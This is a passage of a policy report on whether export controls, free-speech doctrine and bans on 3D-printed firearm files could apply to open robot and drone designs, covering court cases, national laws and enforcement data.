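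Even so, the suppressor rule may change what people can post. From 20 November 2026, it moves suppressors from the munitions list to the Commerce list, except those specially designed for fully automatic guns. The Commerce Department's exclusion for published files has an exception only for guns, frames and receivers, and the department treats suppressors as parts or accessories. A publicly posted suppressor file therefore appears to fall under the exclusion, thirteen years after the State Department objected to one on Defense Distributed's site. Other federal law still restricts who may make a suppressor.

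The State Department gave four reasons for removing suppressors from the munitions list: growing civilian use, the benefits of quieter guns, the many foreign manufacturers, and its assessment that the barriers to obtaining the necessary instructions, materials and skills had become "appreciably lower". The last reason matters for open robots because the government's case for keeping an item on the list weakens as designs and skills spread. A government that waits for a robot design to become popular may therefore find it harder to justify controlling it.

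### The same rules applied to a drone and a humanoid

An open quadcopter design might combine a printed frame, bought motors and ArduPilot, the autopilot used in Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian air bases. Some uncrewed vehicles are on the munitions list. The State Department's August 2025 revisions to the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* added a licence exemption for certain activities with uncrewed underwater vehicles, which would be unnecessary if none of those vehicles were controlled.

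Military use alone does not put an item on the list. When critics of the 2020 transfer objected that soldiers carry the same guns as civilians, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that use by a military does not settle whether an item, such as a sidearm, has an inherently military function. By that reasoning, using a hobby autopilot in one raid would not make it a munition. But posting plans for a drone designed from the start to carry a warhead could require the State Department's approval.

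If the quadcopter is not a munition, the next list to check is the Commerce list. Its entry for civilian drones follows a list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls. The entry has long covered drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some with shorter flight times that can take off in strong gusts. A small racing drone probably falls below those limits, but a long-range fixed-wing design could exceed them.

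A drone's Commerce classification hardly matters for published files, because the exclusion for published material applies whichever entry the drone falls under. The only exceptions are for gun files and some encryption software. The encryption exception could affect a drone that encrypts its radio link, because certain published encryption programs remain controlled unless their source code meets separate conditions. Otherwise, the frame files, wiring diagrams and flight code can be posted freely.

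The Berkeley Humanoid Lite is a simpler case, and export law doesn't stop its design from being posted online either. The Commerce list's main entry for robots is narrow and covers, for example, machines hardened against radiation or built for work around explosives. A desktop-printed humanoid has no such features. Its files and training code are already public, so the exclusion for published material would cover them even if the robot were on the list. Export rules for the weights of large AI models are a separate subject.

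The exclusion covers information but not goods, so a kit of unassembled parts shipped from the United States is an ordinary export and may need a licence, depending on the destination and the buyer. This can affect the many builders who must import their motors and other bought components.

The exclusion also covers only fully public files. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a hypothetical gun website that checked its users and admitted only Americans and Canadians. It said that restricting downloads might mean the files no longer counted as published, which would leave them subject to the EAR. The same reasoning would apply to a robotics laboratory that, out of caution, gave a control model only to approved applicants. This would seldom matter for a humanoid that is not on the Commerce list, because most exports of unlisted items need no licence. But a laboratory sharing files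 for a long-range drone might need a licence for some foreign applicants, even though it could have posted the same files publicly without one.

Other countries' rules are no stricter on this point. The Wassenaar lists exempt technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination, and the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports has the same exemption. The US added its exception for gun files on its own. A similar US exception for robots would bind American designers but would do little about designs that foreign companies develop and post abroad, as Singapore's Menlo could do with its Asimov humanoid. A common rule would be hard to agree on because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and its members include Russia.

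### What a robot version would have to define

A government could copy the gun-file exception and replace "firearm" with some class of robot. The table shows where this substitution causes problems.

| Condition | For a gun file | For a robot file |
|---|---|---|
| Item | a gun in one of four existing entries | a class of robot that has to be separated from ordinary ones |
| Essential part | the frame or receiver | no part has this legal status |
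| Readiness | a machine can make the gun or its receiver | a printer makes only the structural parts |
| Equipment | a printer or machine tool | also the computer that runs the control model |
| Posting | usually a finished file | often a project that changes every week |

The item is probably the hardest part of a robot exception to define. The munitions list describes items by their attributes rather than by product name, as the Fifth Circuit noted, so a drafter could use a robot's range, payload or speed. But those attributes also describe delivery drones and farm machines. A narrower rule could cover only features with little civilian use, such as a weapon mount or software that steers a drone into a person. That would avoid restricting classrooms and laboratories, but it might add little, because the ITAR may already apply to features designed for weapons. A robot exception would be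 most useful for designs that are civilian in purpose but unusually easy to misuse, and nobody has yet found a good way to describe them in law.

The readiness test also works poorly for robot hardware. A gun file that meets the test produces the part that the law treats as the gun, but a person who has printed every structural part of the Berkeley humanoid still has no motors, electronics or working controller. A rule covering those files would mostly control plastic structural parts. If the rule instead required files to produce a working robot, it would cover none, since no printer can make one.

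The test fits software better, but it would cover older, more predictable programs and miss the most versatile models. If a control model counted as ready when it could run a robot with little or no further work, an autopilot such as ArduPilot would probably qualify because it needs only routine set-up. So would a walking policy trained for one robot. A general vision-language-action model would probably not qualify, because it needs fine-tuning for each new machine. A drafter could lower the threshold to include such models, but a threshold that allowed for hours of training would also cover much ordinary research code.

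A gun designer can finish a file and upload it once, whereas open robot projects continually publish corrections and new versions, often with contributors in several countries. If each version and each repost needed its own licence, and the Bureau applied its policy of denial, American developers would have to leave such projects or continue the work in private. A government could avoid this by licensing whole projects or reviewing applications case by case, but it would then need staff who could judge whether a change to flight-control code had made a drone more dangerous.

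The drafter would also have to decide whether to cover designs that are already public. The gun-file exception does, and a robot version on the same terms would make thousands of existing copies on US websites potential violations the day it took effect. Exempting old files would avoid that, but anyone could still copy and improve today's autopilots and humanoid designs.

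## Is a design file or a control model protected speech?

In the United States, a robot controller's source code is probably speech, but a machine-ready print file probably is not unless its publisher can show that people use it to communicate. Courts have not settled the status of design files or model weights, and the lawsuits over export rules for gun files ended without resolving whether design files are speech. The answer matters because the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", is the main constitutional obstacle to a ban on posting designs.

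A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the file. If it doesn't, a legislature can restrict the file fairly freely. If it does, a court can still uphold the restriction, but the government has to justify it, and how hard that is depends on what the law targets. A law aimed at the content of speech must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. A law aimed at something else, such as what a program does, faces an easier test called intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

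### Three early cases about code

The first two cases concerned encryption software, which the government then controlled as strictly as some weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

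Programmers write and read source code, which a compiler translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Bernstein had submitted expert statements to that effect, and the government had offered no evidence against them. Fletcher rejected the argument that source code loses protection because it can also operate a computer, but expressed no view on object code.

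The panel also objected to the licensing system. A rule that makes people get permission before they publish is a prior restraint, which US courts treat with particular suspicion. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They could take as long as they liked once an application had gone to the president, and no court could review the result. Someone could raise the same objections to a licensing scheme for robot designs if it had these features. But Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent, because an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The dispute became moot before they did.

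Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that export controls covered four of his five programs. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software.

In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (Chief Judge Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court considers what the code does only when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must then show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. The government had just amended the encryption rules at issue, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court without applying this test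 to them.

The third publisher, Eric Corley, lost in court. He ran a magazine and website for hackers, and in November 1999 he posted DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. He published the source code and object code with an article about how the protection had been broken, because he thought readers would want to see the evidence. Eight film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools.

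The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001) accepted that code is speech when it conveys information to people. The judges still upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, or knowingly linking to it. In their view, the law targeted only the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which is not speech. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the order satisfied it.

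When Corley compared code to a blueprint, the Second Circuit replied that a blueprint has no effect until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas code can take effect after one click. A design file for a robot falls between the two. It resembles code because a person can print a bracket without understanding its shape. But assembling the robot may then take that person several days, which is closer to working from a blueprint.

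### What the Third Circuit decided about gun files

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed, the Texas publisher of the Liberator pistol files, to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. The legislature passed a criminal law that November. Blackman and Flores (2026), who represent Defense Distributed and its fellow plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, reproduce the law's text in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

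New Jersey law makes it a crime to distribute certain gun design files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. It covers "digital instructions in the form of computer-aided design files or other code" that are stored and displayed as a digital model and "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component. Distributing includes publishing, sharing, advertising or offering a file, whether or not anyone pays. The law defines a 3D printer as any computer-driven machine that can produce an object from a digital model, which seems broad enough to include a milling machine.

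Unlike the federal exception for gun files, the law covers magazines and transfers between Americans. It also expressly covers design files, so a file doesn't have to be in a form that a machine can execute.

The two plaintiffs argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of their case on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that courts cannot assume it does. The amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

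Krause reached this conclusion partly by rejecting a comparison that the Sixth Circuit had drawn in Junger's case between source code and musical scores. Few people can read either, but code can carry out a task with no expression involved, while a score has no purely functional use. Krause also pointed out that an act does not become speech merely because it could teach somebody something. Nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank to show someone how to do it, and laws against distributing computer viruses do not violate the First Amendment just because programmers write viruses in code.

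The publishers also argued that their files were information and that the First Amendment protects information. Krause replied by citing aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book, even though they contain a great deal of information.

To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider:

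- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what, since a programmer may be addressing another person or only a machine;
- its purpose, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

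The judges did not rank these factors or apply them to a gun file, because they found that the publishers' complaint lacked enough detail. It listed file types such as .stl, .stp and .txt without identifying which were design files and which were machine-ready. It also mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, a phrase that could have meant a history of the pistol, which New Jersey's law does not restrict. The publishers claimed only that every file was important technical, scientific, artistic and political expression. The lower court had invited them to add detail, but they declined, and the dismissal became final.

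The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether a CAD file is speech. Krause noted that CAD files and machine-ready files may not fit neatly into the distinction between source code and object code, but went no further. The judges also did not decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if the First Amendment did apply. The New York Law Journal published an article by Everytown, which had supported the state in court, under a stronger headline, *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). More accurately, these publishers failed to show a barrier. Another publisher with a fuller complaint about the same kind of file might win.

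Cody Wilson of Defense Distributed disputes that the complaint lacked detail. He told Courthouse News that the publishers had described what they did, and called the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question".

### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Court affirms computer code used to 3D-print firearms isn’t automatically protected speech*). On 10 August, the publishers asked the Supreme Court to take it. Their main argument about speech is that the Third Circuit considered function too early. Blackman and Flores note that courts treat incitement and threats as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. They want courts to treat code the same way, deciding first whether it is speech and then weighing its function, as in Junger's case. They also say that their files do not execute themselves, and that making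 a gun from one takes additional software, equipment and human judgment.

In practice, the two approaches differ in who has to prove what. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, a state must justify its restriction once someone shows that programmers communicate in the code. Under the Third Circuit's rule, a publisher must first explain what the files are, who uses them and what they express. Blackman and Flores warn that for unfamiliar technology this could require expert-level detail before a case has properly begun. That could burden volunteers who maintain an open robot design and have no lawyer. But a robotics project usually has a manual, a research paper or discussions among its contributors that would supply much of the evidence.

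The conflict between the courts may also be narrower than the petition suggests. Junger wrote source code to teach people about computers, and that code would probably also pass the Third Circuit's test. The two rules would differ most on files that people could use to communicate but mostly don't.

Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted its five factors in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*, according to Blackman and Flores. The judge refused temporary protection because the publisher had not supplied enough facts to apply the factors. So neither court has yet used them to decide whether a particular file is speech.

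New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition for U.S. Supreme Court review in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), according to the docket (No. 26-184). The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed a brief opposing review on 25 November. By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case. The request suggests some interest, but the Court turns down most petitions even after asking for a response.

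The petition also raises a dispute about which court should hear the case. A Texas court transferred it to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was unlawful, and the New Jersey court declined to send it back. If the Supreme Court heard only that dispute and sided with the publishers, the case would probably return to Texas, where the courts would take up the question about code from the beginning.

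### Applying the factors to four robot files

An open robot release contains several kinds of file, and the Third Circuit's factors could lead to a different answer for each. None of the cases above involved a robot or a neural network, so the last column of the table is a prediction.

| File | Who or what uses it | Main purpose | What a person can learn from it | Case for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
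| Editable arm design | engineers and students, with design software | to study, change and eventually build the arm | how the parts fit and move | fairly strong, though no ruling on CAD |
| Machine-ready print file | a printer | to make one part | very little | weak |
| Commented controller source code | programmers, then a compiler | to explain the controller and run it | how the controller works, and often why | strong |
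| Model weights | a computer, and researchers who test or retrain the model | to produce movements | little without running experiments | uncertain, probably weak for a finished controller |

Commented source code is the easiest of the four to defend as protected speech. Comments are notes that programmers write for other people, and the compiler ignores them. Contributors to an autopilot such as ArduPilot read each other's code, criticise it and suggest changes, which is close to the use that persuaded the judges in Bernstein's case. Even so, a court could uphold a ban on code that steers a drone into a person if the ban targeted that function, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS.

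An editable arm design also has a good claim to protection as speech. The Berkeley humanoid's designers published their files with a paper that explains their choices, and other engineers can open the files to see how a joint works. A state would argue that most people who download such a file only want to print it. The result could depend on evidence of how people use the design, which a research group could produce more easily than an anonymous uploader.

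The print file has the weakest claim to protection because it is mostly a list of movements for a machine. The Second Circuit treated a programmer's communication with a computer as never protected. An engineer can read a print file to check the printer settings, so a publisher could claim that it communicates something. The publisher would have to show that people use it that way, and most don't. A project that couldn't publish the print file would lose little if it could still publish the editable design, since users can generate their own print files.

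It is harder to predict whether weights would count as protected speech. A training process set the numbers, so no person wrote them individually, and nobody can tell from reading them how a robot will move. Weights resemble object code in this respect, but are even harder to interpret. Krause's comparison with aeronautical charts also weakens the publisher's case, since weights and charts are both technical products that people rely on rather than read.

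There is still a serious argument for treating weights as protected speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can test their claims, and Fletcher considered it important that cryptographers could compile source code to check whether a method worked. The outside developer who released a walking policy for Asimov v1 could argue that publishing it let others check the reported success rates. This argument is stronger for weights published with a paper than for the same weights sold in a finished product.

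A language model's publisher can argue that restricting the model also restricts speech, because the model produces words, and a court might accept this. A robot control model's publisher mostly lacks this argument because the model produces positions for motors. Some vision-language-action models may also generate text along the way, but people use them to move a robot.

How a publisher presents a file can affect its status. The Second Circuit had earlier denied protection to a currency-trading program because its sellers told customers to follow its signals without second-guessing them. The judges accepted that the same signals might have been speech for customers who used them as advice. By the same reasoning, a robot controller advertised as ready to run would have a weaker claim to protection than one released for study. But a publisher can't make a file safe from regulation just by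 attaching an essay. The courts made Corley take down his program even though he had posted it with a genuine article.

### Could a law define a dangerous robot file?

A ban can be unconstitutional if people can't tell what it forbids, even when it has nothing to do with speech. The publishers argued that the phrase "may be used" in New Jersey's law had this problem. They said a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another, so nobody could know in advance which files were illegal.

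Krause rejected the argument. The law covers only digital models and similar instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Whether a file can do this is a question of fact and does not depend on the downloader's skill. Some cases will be close, but prosecutors would have to prove them beyond a reasonable doubt. The publishers had also conceded that the law clearly covered some of their files.

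The definition works because "firearm" has an established legal meaning. A law that used "robot" instead would still be fairly clear, but it would cover every printable bracket, because Krause read New Jersey's law as applying to a qualifying file regardless of its other uses. Ignoring other uses matters little for a pistol receiver, but nearly all of a robot part's uses are outside robotics.

Adding the word "dangerous" would reduce the number of files covered but make the law vague, a problem New Jersey avoided. The Supreme Court has struck down criminal laws that depended on wholly subjective judgments with nothing to narrow them. Precise limits on speed or payload would avoid the vagueness but, like an export rule, would also cover delivery drones and farm machines.

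A law limited to weapon features, such as a bomb-release device or software that steers a drone into people, could probably be nearly as precise as New Jersey's, at least for the hardware. The software would cause more argument, because a program that recognises and follows people is useful for filming and rescue work, and a small change might turn it into one that steers a drone into them. A prosecutor would then need to prove either that the published version could already do this or that its author intended it to.

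If a court decided that the First Amendment covered the files, a narrow ban would be easier to defend. Under intermediate scrutiny, a ban on all humanoid designs would burden a great deal of research, and the state would have little evidence of harm from humanoids to justify it. A ban on bomb-release designs would burden much less speech and address a kind of attack that has already happened. The state would still have to show that the ban reduced the harm in a direct and material way, as Martin put it, which would be difficult if the same designs stayed available on foreign websites.

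Most other countries do not face this constitutional problem in the same form. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows limits that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety and preventing crime. Canada's Charter of Rights similarly allows reasonable limits that the government can justify. Courts in these countries can still strike down an excessive ban, but they would usually focus less on whether a file is speech than on whether the restriction is proportionate. A European government could therefore probably restrict a class of robot files more easily than an American state could, if it had evidence of harm, though it would have less power over copies on American websites.

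## Have bans on firearm files kept them from spreading?

Bans have not kept firearm files from spreading. In 2025 people could still find them on the ordinary web, often with the same file on several sites. Bans have made at least one well-known publisher screen its customers, and they have allowed police in some countries to charge people before anyone builds a gun. But there is no sign that any government has removed a popular design from circulation.

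### The first files and their copies

Defense Distributed released the files for its Liberator pistol in early May 2013. According to Walther's *Printing Insecurity* (2015), people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before a letter from the State Department led the group to take them down. Kim Dotcom, who ran the file-sharing service Mega from New Zealand, also removed the copies stored there, calling them a "threat to the security of the community". Neither takedown affected the copies people already had, and Walther thought it practically impossible to withdraw the files from the internet.

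Downloads are a poor guide to how many guns people made. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) collected 186 cases from police, press and expert reports between 2014 and August 2023. Fully printed guns, such as the Liberator, appeared in only 14. Most people who downloaded the pistol were probably just curious.

Ten years after the takedown, the Liberator was still easy to find. Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, recorded 2,133 entries for about 1,000 distinct gun designs on seven websites. More than 70 entries were for the Liberator or a variant. New postings rose sharply in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2022. The researchers found most of their sources through a public Reddit forum with around 74,000 members, and did not search the dark web, which requires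 special software to reach.

More recent download figures come from the sites themselves. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) cites one popular site's claim of more than 15,000 downloads for a semi-automatic pistol and more than 11,000 for a device that makes pistols fire automatically. These figures can count the same person several times, and they miss copies that people get elsewhere.

### What happens when a platform removes files

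A large site can keep itself nearly free of gun files. On Thingiverse, a general library of printable objects, the 2023 census found only one gun design, for a shotgun, which the site later removed under its own policy. Google Drive and the code-hosting site GitHub held gun files, but nobody had updated those collections for several years.

When YouTube and Reddit tightened their rules, firearm designers moved to file-sharing and chat services that allowed them to continue, as Schaufelbühl and colleagues describe. Their earlier census found that collections of designs often vanished from one site and reappeared on another. Some platforms therefore hosted fewer designs while the total number kept growing.

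In March 2025 the Manhattan District Attorney asked Creality, a large Chinese maker of 3D printers, to remove gun blueprints from its online library. Everytown supports such requests and legal bans on distributing the files, but concedes that the bans are hard to enforce everywhere and that determined lawbreakers will still find copies. It now puts more emphasis on printers designed not to make guns.

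Removal can also make police work harder. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, keeps a database of printed-gun cases. He writes in *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (2025) that online monitoring of chat rooms helped police stop several plots. He told SBS, for its report *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot*, that a harsh crackdown would push the market further underground, where investigators see less of it. His prediction is believable given the moves between platforms.

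### What New Jersey's ban changed

New Jersey changed how one publisher, Defense Distributed, treats people in that state. In July 2018, the state's attorney general sent the company a letter threatening legal action under public nuisance and negligence laws, and the files were off its website by 31 July. From August to November, according to Krause, the company ran the site as a shop and mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards. The state's criminal law followed that November.

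Defense Distributed put the files back online in 2020 and still offers them, now through encrypted transfers to customers it has screened. It refuses anyone who lives in New Jersey or is there at the time, unless that person holds a federal firearms licence. It also refuses people outside the United States.

The company took the files down about three months before distributing them became a crime in New Jersey, so the state's threat of a civil suit may have been enough. But the company was also under pressure from a federal court in Seattle, which was blocking the files' release that summer. The criminal law survived a constitutional challenge in the Third Circuit in 2026, and its clearest effect is the screening of New Jersey residents.

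Screening works on the site that uses it. Schaufelbühl and colleagues, working in Switzerland, Belgium and Canada, could not download anything from DEFCAD, the file library that Defense Distributed founded, because it charged for access, blocked foreign visitors and required a US social security number. They could still record which guns it listed, and they found many duplicates across the sites they searched. Most of those sites let anyone download plans for free, including New Jersey residents whom DEFCAD turns away.

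### Which places punish sharing or having a file

Most US state laws on gun files apply to people who distribute them. Laws in Australia and Singapore also apply to people who possess them, so police can act without finding the source.

| Place | What the law covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Delaware | distribution within the state | New Jersey exempts files given to licensed manufacturers |
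| California | distribution, through civil suits and, since January 2026, wider criminal liability | unlicensed recipient |
| New York (2026) | distribution | recipient lacks a state gunsmith licence or a federal firearms licence |
| New York (2026) | possession | intent to make an illegal item or to pass the file to someone barred from having it |
| New South Wales | possession, up to 14 years in prison | no authorisation |
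| Tasmania | possession, up to 21 years in prison | no authorisation |
| Singapore | possession and downloading | applies to manuals for printed guns |
| Canada | possession | purpose of making or trafficking a gun |

New York's ban is recent and fairly mild. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10* makes it a class A misdemeanor, which carries less than a year in jail, to knowingly give gun-making code to a person without both licences. Possessing the code with unlawful intent is a separate misdemeanor, according to the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters*. An earlier draft made both offences felonies. EFF, a digital rights group, objected in April 2026 that the draft could expose journalists, researchers and artists to felony charges. Colorado legislators dropped a similar provision.

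California also lets people sue those who distribute files. A civil suit requires less proof than a prosecution and can cost a company a lot of money, so it threatens an identifiable business with assets much more than an anonymous designer abroad. Everytown described the law in July 2025 without citing a suit that had succeeded under it. Long Island Business reports that California widened both civil and criminal liability for sharing files from the start of 2026, which is too recent to judge.

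Australia has gone furthest in making it an offence to possess firearm files. New South Wales created the first such offence in 2015, and RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, lists the maximum sentences there and in Tasmania. SBS reported in 2026 that most Australian jurisdictions now ban possession. The Australian Capital Territory acted after the mass shooting at Bondi in December 2025. Police reported finding printed parts for a shotgun accessory at a rental property used by the alleged attackers.

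The New South Wales offence is also broad. According to The Conversation's *The legal minefield of 3D printed guns*, the offence's definition of a blueprint includes any digital "reproduction of a technical drawing of the design of an object". The offence applies only to blueprints for making firearms, but the definition does not make clear how closely a drawing of an ordinary part, such as a spring or a tube, must be connected with a gun.

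Britain had no specific offence covering gun files in 2024, and its National Crime Agency was asking for one, according to Dass's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (2024). Prosecutors could still use the files as evidence of a more serious crime. Jacob Graham, a 20-year-old from Liverpool who planned to kill more than 50 people, had a 3D printer and manuals for a printed gun. A court convicted him of preparing acts of terrorism, although it was unclear whether he had started to make the gun.

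### Do police use the charge?

Police do charge people with possessing gun files, but usually alongside another offence. When South Australia Police (2023) consulted on a possession offence, they said it would let officers act "before any firearms are constructed".

Some cases involve only a file. Among the 186 cases, Schaufelbühl and colleagues mention one man in England convicted of possessing files for printed guns. GNET's list of nine extremists includes people who had designs but no gun. In Australia, counter-terrorism police charged a man before he had made a weapon, saying he had made significant preparations. He faced a maximum sentence of 14 years, according to TechNadu's *Man Arrested in Australia for Possession of Firearm 3D Printing Blueprints*.

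In the better-documented Australian convictions, the defendant also had weapons or parts.

- Sicen Sun was the first person in Australia to face sentencing over a blueprint, according to CIO. Police acting on a tip-off found that he had made several weapons at home, including a copy of a gun from a computer game. The charges also included advertising a firearm for sale.
- Ordie Olah received 18 months in January 2026 for having a blueprint and a printed gun part while under an order banning him from having firearms, 2EC's *Olah sentenced to 18 months in jail over 3D gun offences* (2026) reported. He had a conviction for similar offences from 2020.
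- Artem Vasilyev received four years and nine months for 22 firearm offences, after police searching his Adelaide home in 2021 found a printed semi-automatic rifle and a document on making guns. A court cleared him of terrorism charges.

Vasilyev's case suggests that prosecutors often don't need a file offence once somebody has made a gun. Two years after that search, South Australia was still considering whether to create one. In Olah's case, the gun part alone was enough to breach the order against him, so it is hard to tell how much the blueprint added to his sentence.

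A possession charge is most useful in the short period after someone has obtained a file but before they have made anything illegal. Police rarely know about a suspect that early without a tip-off, an informant or access to a chat room, so a ban on possession helps investigators who are already watching someone but does little to help them find new suspects.

### What arrest figures can and can't show

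Cases involving printed guns have risen steeply in countries with and without file bans. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten a year worldwide until 2020, then a sharp increase. The trade news site 3DPrint.com counted one arrest in 2013, 142 in 2023 and 64 in the first half of 2024 (*3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*, 2024).

| Country | Cases, 2014 to August 2023 | Arrests, 2013 to mid-2024 |
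|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 126 |
| Canada | 40 | 107 |
| Australia | 15 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 30 |
| World | 186 | 342 |

Both columns rely heavily on press reports and miss many cases. South Australia, with about 7% of Australia's population, recorded 46 incidents and 81 seized printed guns between May 2020 and January 2026, according to the Government of South Australia's *Taking aim at a new target*. Even allowing for the longer period, a national total of 15 cases must be far too low. A single operation can also distort a country's figure. France had no arrests in the previous year's data, then 14 from one raid on a trafficking network in Marseille.

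Canada had about five times as many cases per person as the United States, and Australia had three times as many. This doesn't mean strict laws backfire, because printing a gun is more attractive where guns are hard to buy, and police in those countries have more offences to charge. A new ban on files can also lead to arrests, so a rising count may reflect enforcement as well as crime. Over the same years, printers became cheaper and the designs more reliable. Nobody has compared similar places with and without a file ban in a way that would separate these causes.

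Only eight of the 186 recorded cases involved a shooting, and in some of those the gun was a conventional one with a printed part. Dass counted 80 cases involving people under 25 up to August 2025, of which eight included a shot, mostly by accident. Police made most of their arrests before anyone used a weapon, so the number of shootings may understate the danger, but these counts do not show large-scale violence with printed guns.

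### The FGC-9 in countries with strict gun laws

The FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun, is a harder test of file bans than the totals are. Jacob Duygu, who lived in Germany and called himself JStark1809, released it in 2020. He designed it for people whose countries restrict gun parts as well as guns, so it combines printed pieces with ordinary hardware and needs no regulated component. That left governments little to control except the file, the ammunition and the finished weapon.

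The design spread anyway. It appeared in 46 of the 186 cases, far more than any other model, and Dass found in 2025 that it was still the most common printed gun worldwide. Police have linked it to a neo-Nazi cell in Finland, a plot against an Islamic centre in Leeds, an anarchist in Italy and four young men accused of trafficking guns in Greece. Sellers in Europe have offered finished copies for €900 to €2,500.

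New South Wales banned possession of gun blueprints five years before the FGC-9 existed. Yet a detective from the state, who heads Australia's working group on illicit firearms, told SBS that police commonly seize the gun. The ban may have stopped some people from building one, but it did not keep the design out of the country.

After Duygu died in 2021, others published improved versions. ICSR's *Behind the Mask* (2023), a study of his extremist messages, notes that designers have released scores of printed guns more reliable than the Liberator, and that anyone can get the files for free. GNET reports that most of the people who design and test these guns live in the United States, where much of this work is legal. European and Australian authorities can use bans to punish people who download the files in their own countries, but they can't stop American designers from releasing more.

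The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. Dass writes that printing a gun takes considerable time and skill, and that the gun's quality depends on its maker. A 17-year-old in Singapore who planned attacks on mosques talked to an American gun maker about printing a gun but gave up the idea because of "cost and technical issues". Singapore bans the manuals, but he did not give that as a reason. In Europe, however, printing is cheaper than buying, since an illegal gun costs about £5,000 and a printed one a few hundred pounds at most.

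### Are the files harder to find?

Bans may have made gun files slightly harder to find, mainly for people who would give up after one refusal. The best recent data come from a November 2024 survey of 9,951 adults, reported in *The availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians* (Voce and Morgan, 2026). Several parts of Australia already banned possession of gun files by then. In the survey, 2.4% had seen gun files for sale on the public internet and 0.9% had seen them for sale on the dark web.

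The public internet was therefore the more common place to see them, but this partly reflects where people spend their time. Only 1.6% of respondents had used or tried to use the dark web in the previous year. The survey also asked about files for sale, so it may have missed people who saw free ones. An earlier study that Voce and Morgan cite found blueprints listed on dark web markets in 2019 at an average price of A$77. Some sellers evidently thought buyers would pay for anonymity or would not know that similar files were free elsewhere.

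Another 1.1% said that they or someone they knew had bought or traded such files. This was only 114 people from a paid online panel, and careless answers could explain a good part of such a small share. But nearly 10% of them admitted to owning a gun without a licence, compared with 0.2% of those who reported no such trade, and they were much more likely to have had contact with the police or courts over violence. If those answers are honest, the people it is most important to keep from getting these files are among those least likely to obey a ban.

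A ban probably deters hobbyists with no criminal plans more than people planning crimes, because the hobbyists have a career to lose and little reason to take the risk. Deterring them could still reduce harm if fewer people then test and improve the designs. No one has measured whether it does, and the number of new designs kept growing while these laws were in force.

### The same bans applied to robot files

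Takedowns would work better on robot designers than on gun designers, at least at first. Duygu and many other gun designers published under false names and expected governments to object. The University of California, Hugging Face and Menlo publish robot designs under their own names, on mainstream sites, and they have funding and reputations to protect. A letter like New Jersey's would probably get their files removed within days.

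Losing the main site would also hurt a robot project more than a gun project. Builders of open humanoids depend on corrected parts lists, new wiring diagrams and software updates, as the first months of the Berkeley robot showed. An old humanoid release may contain the mistakes that stopped earlier builders, whereas an old copy of a gun file can be enough to make the gun. A takedown could therefore slow the spread of an experimental robot. It would do less to a mature autopilot such as ArduPilot, which already works and which thousands of people could keep maintaining elsewhere.

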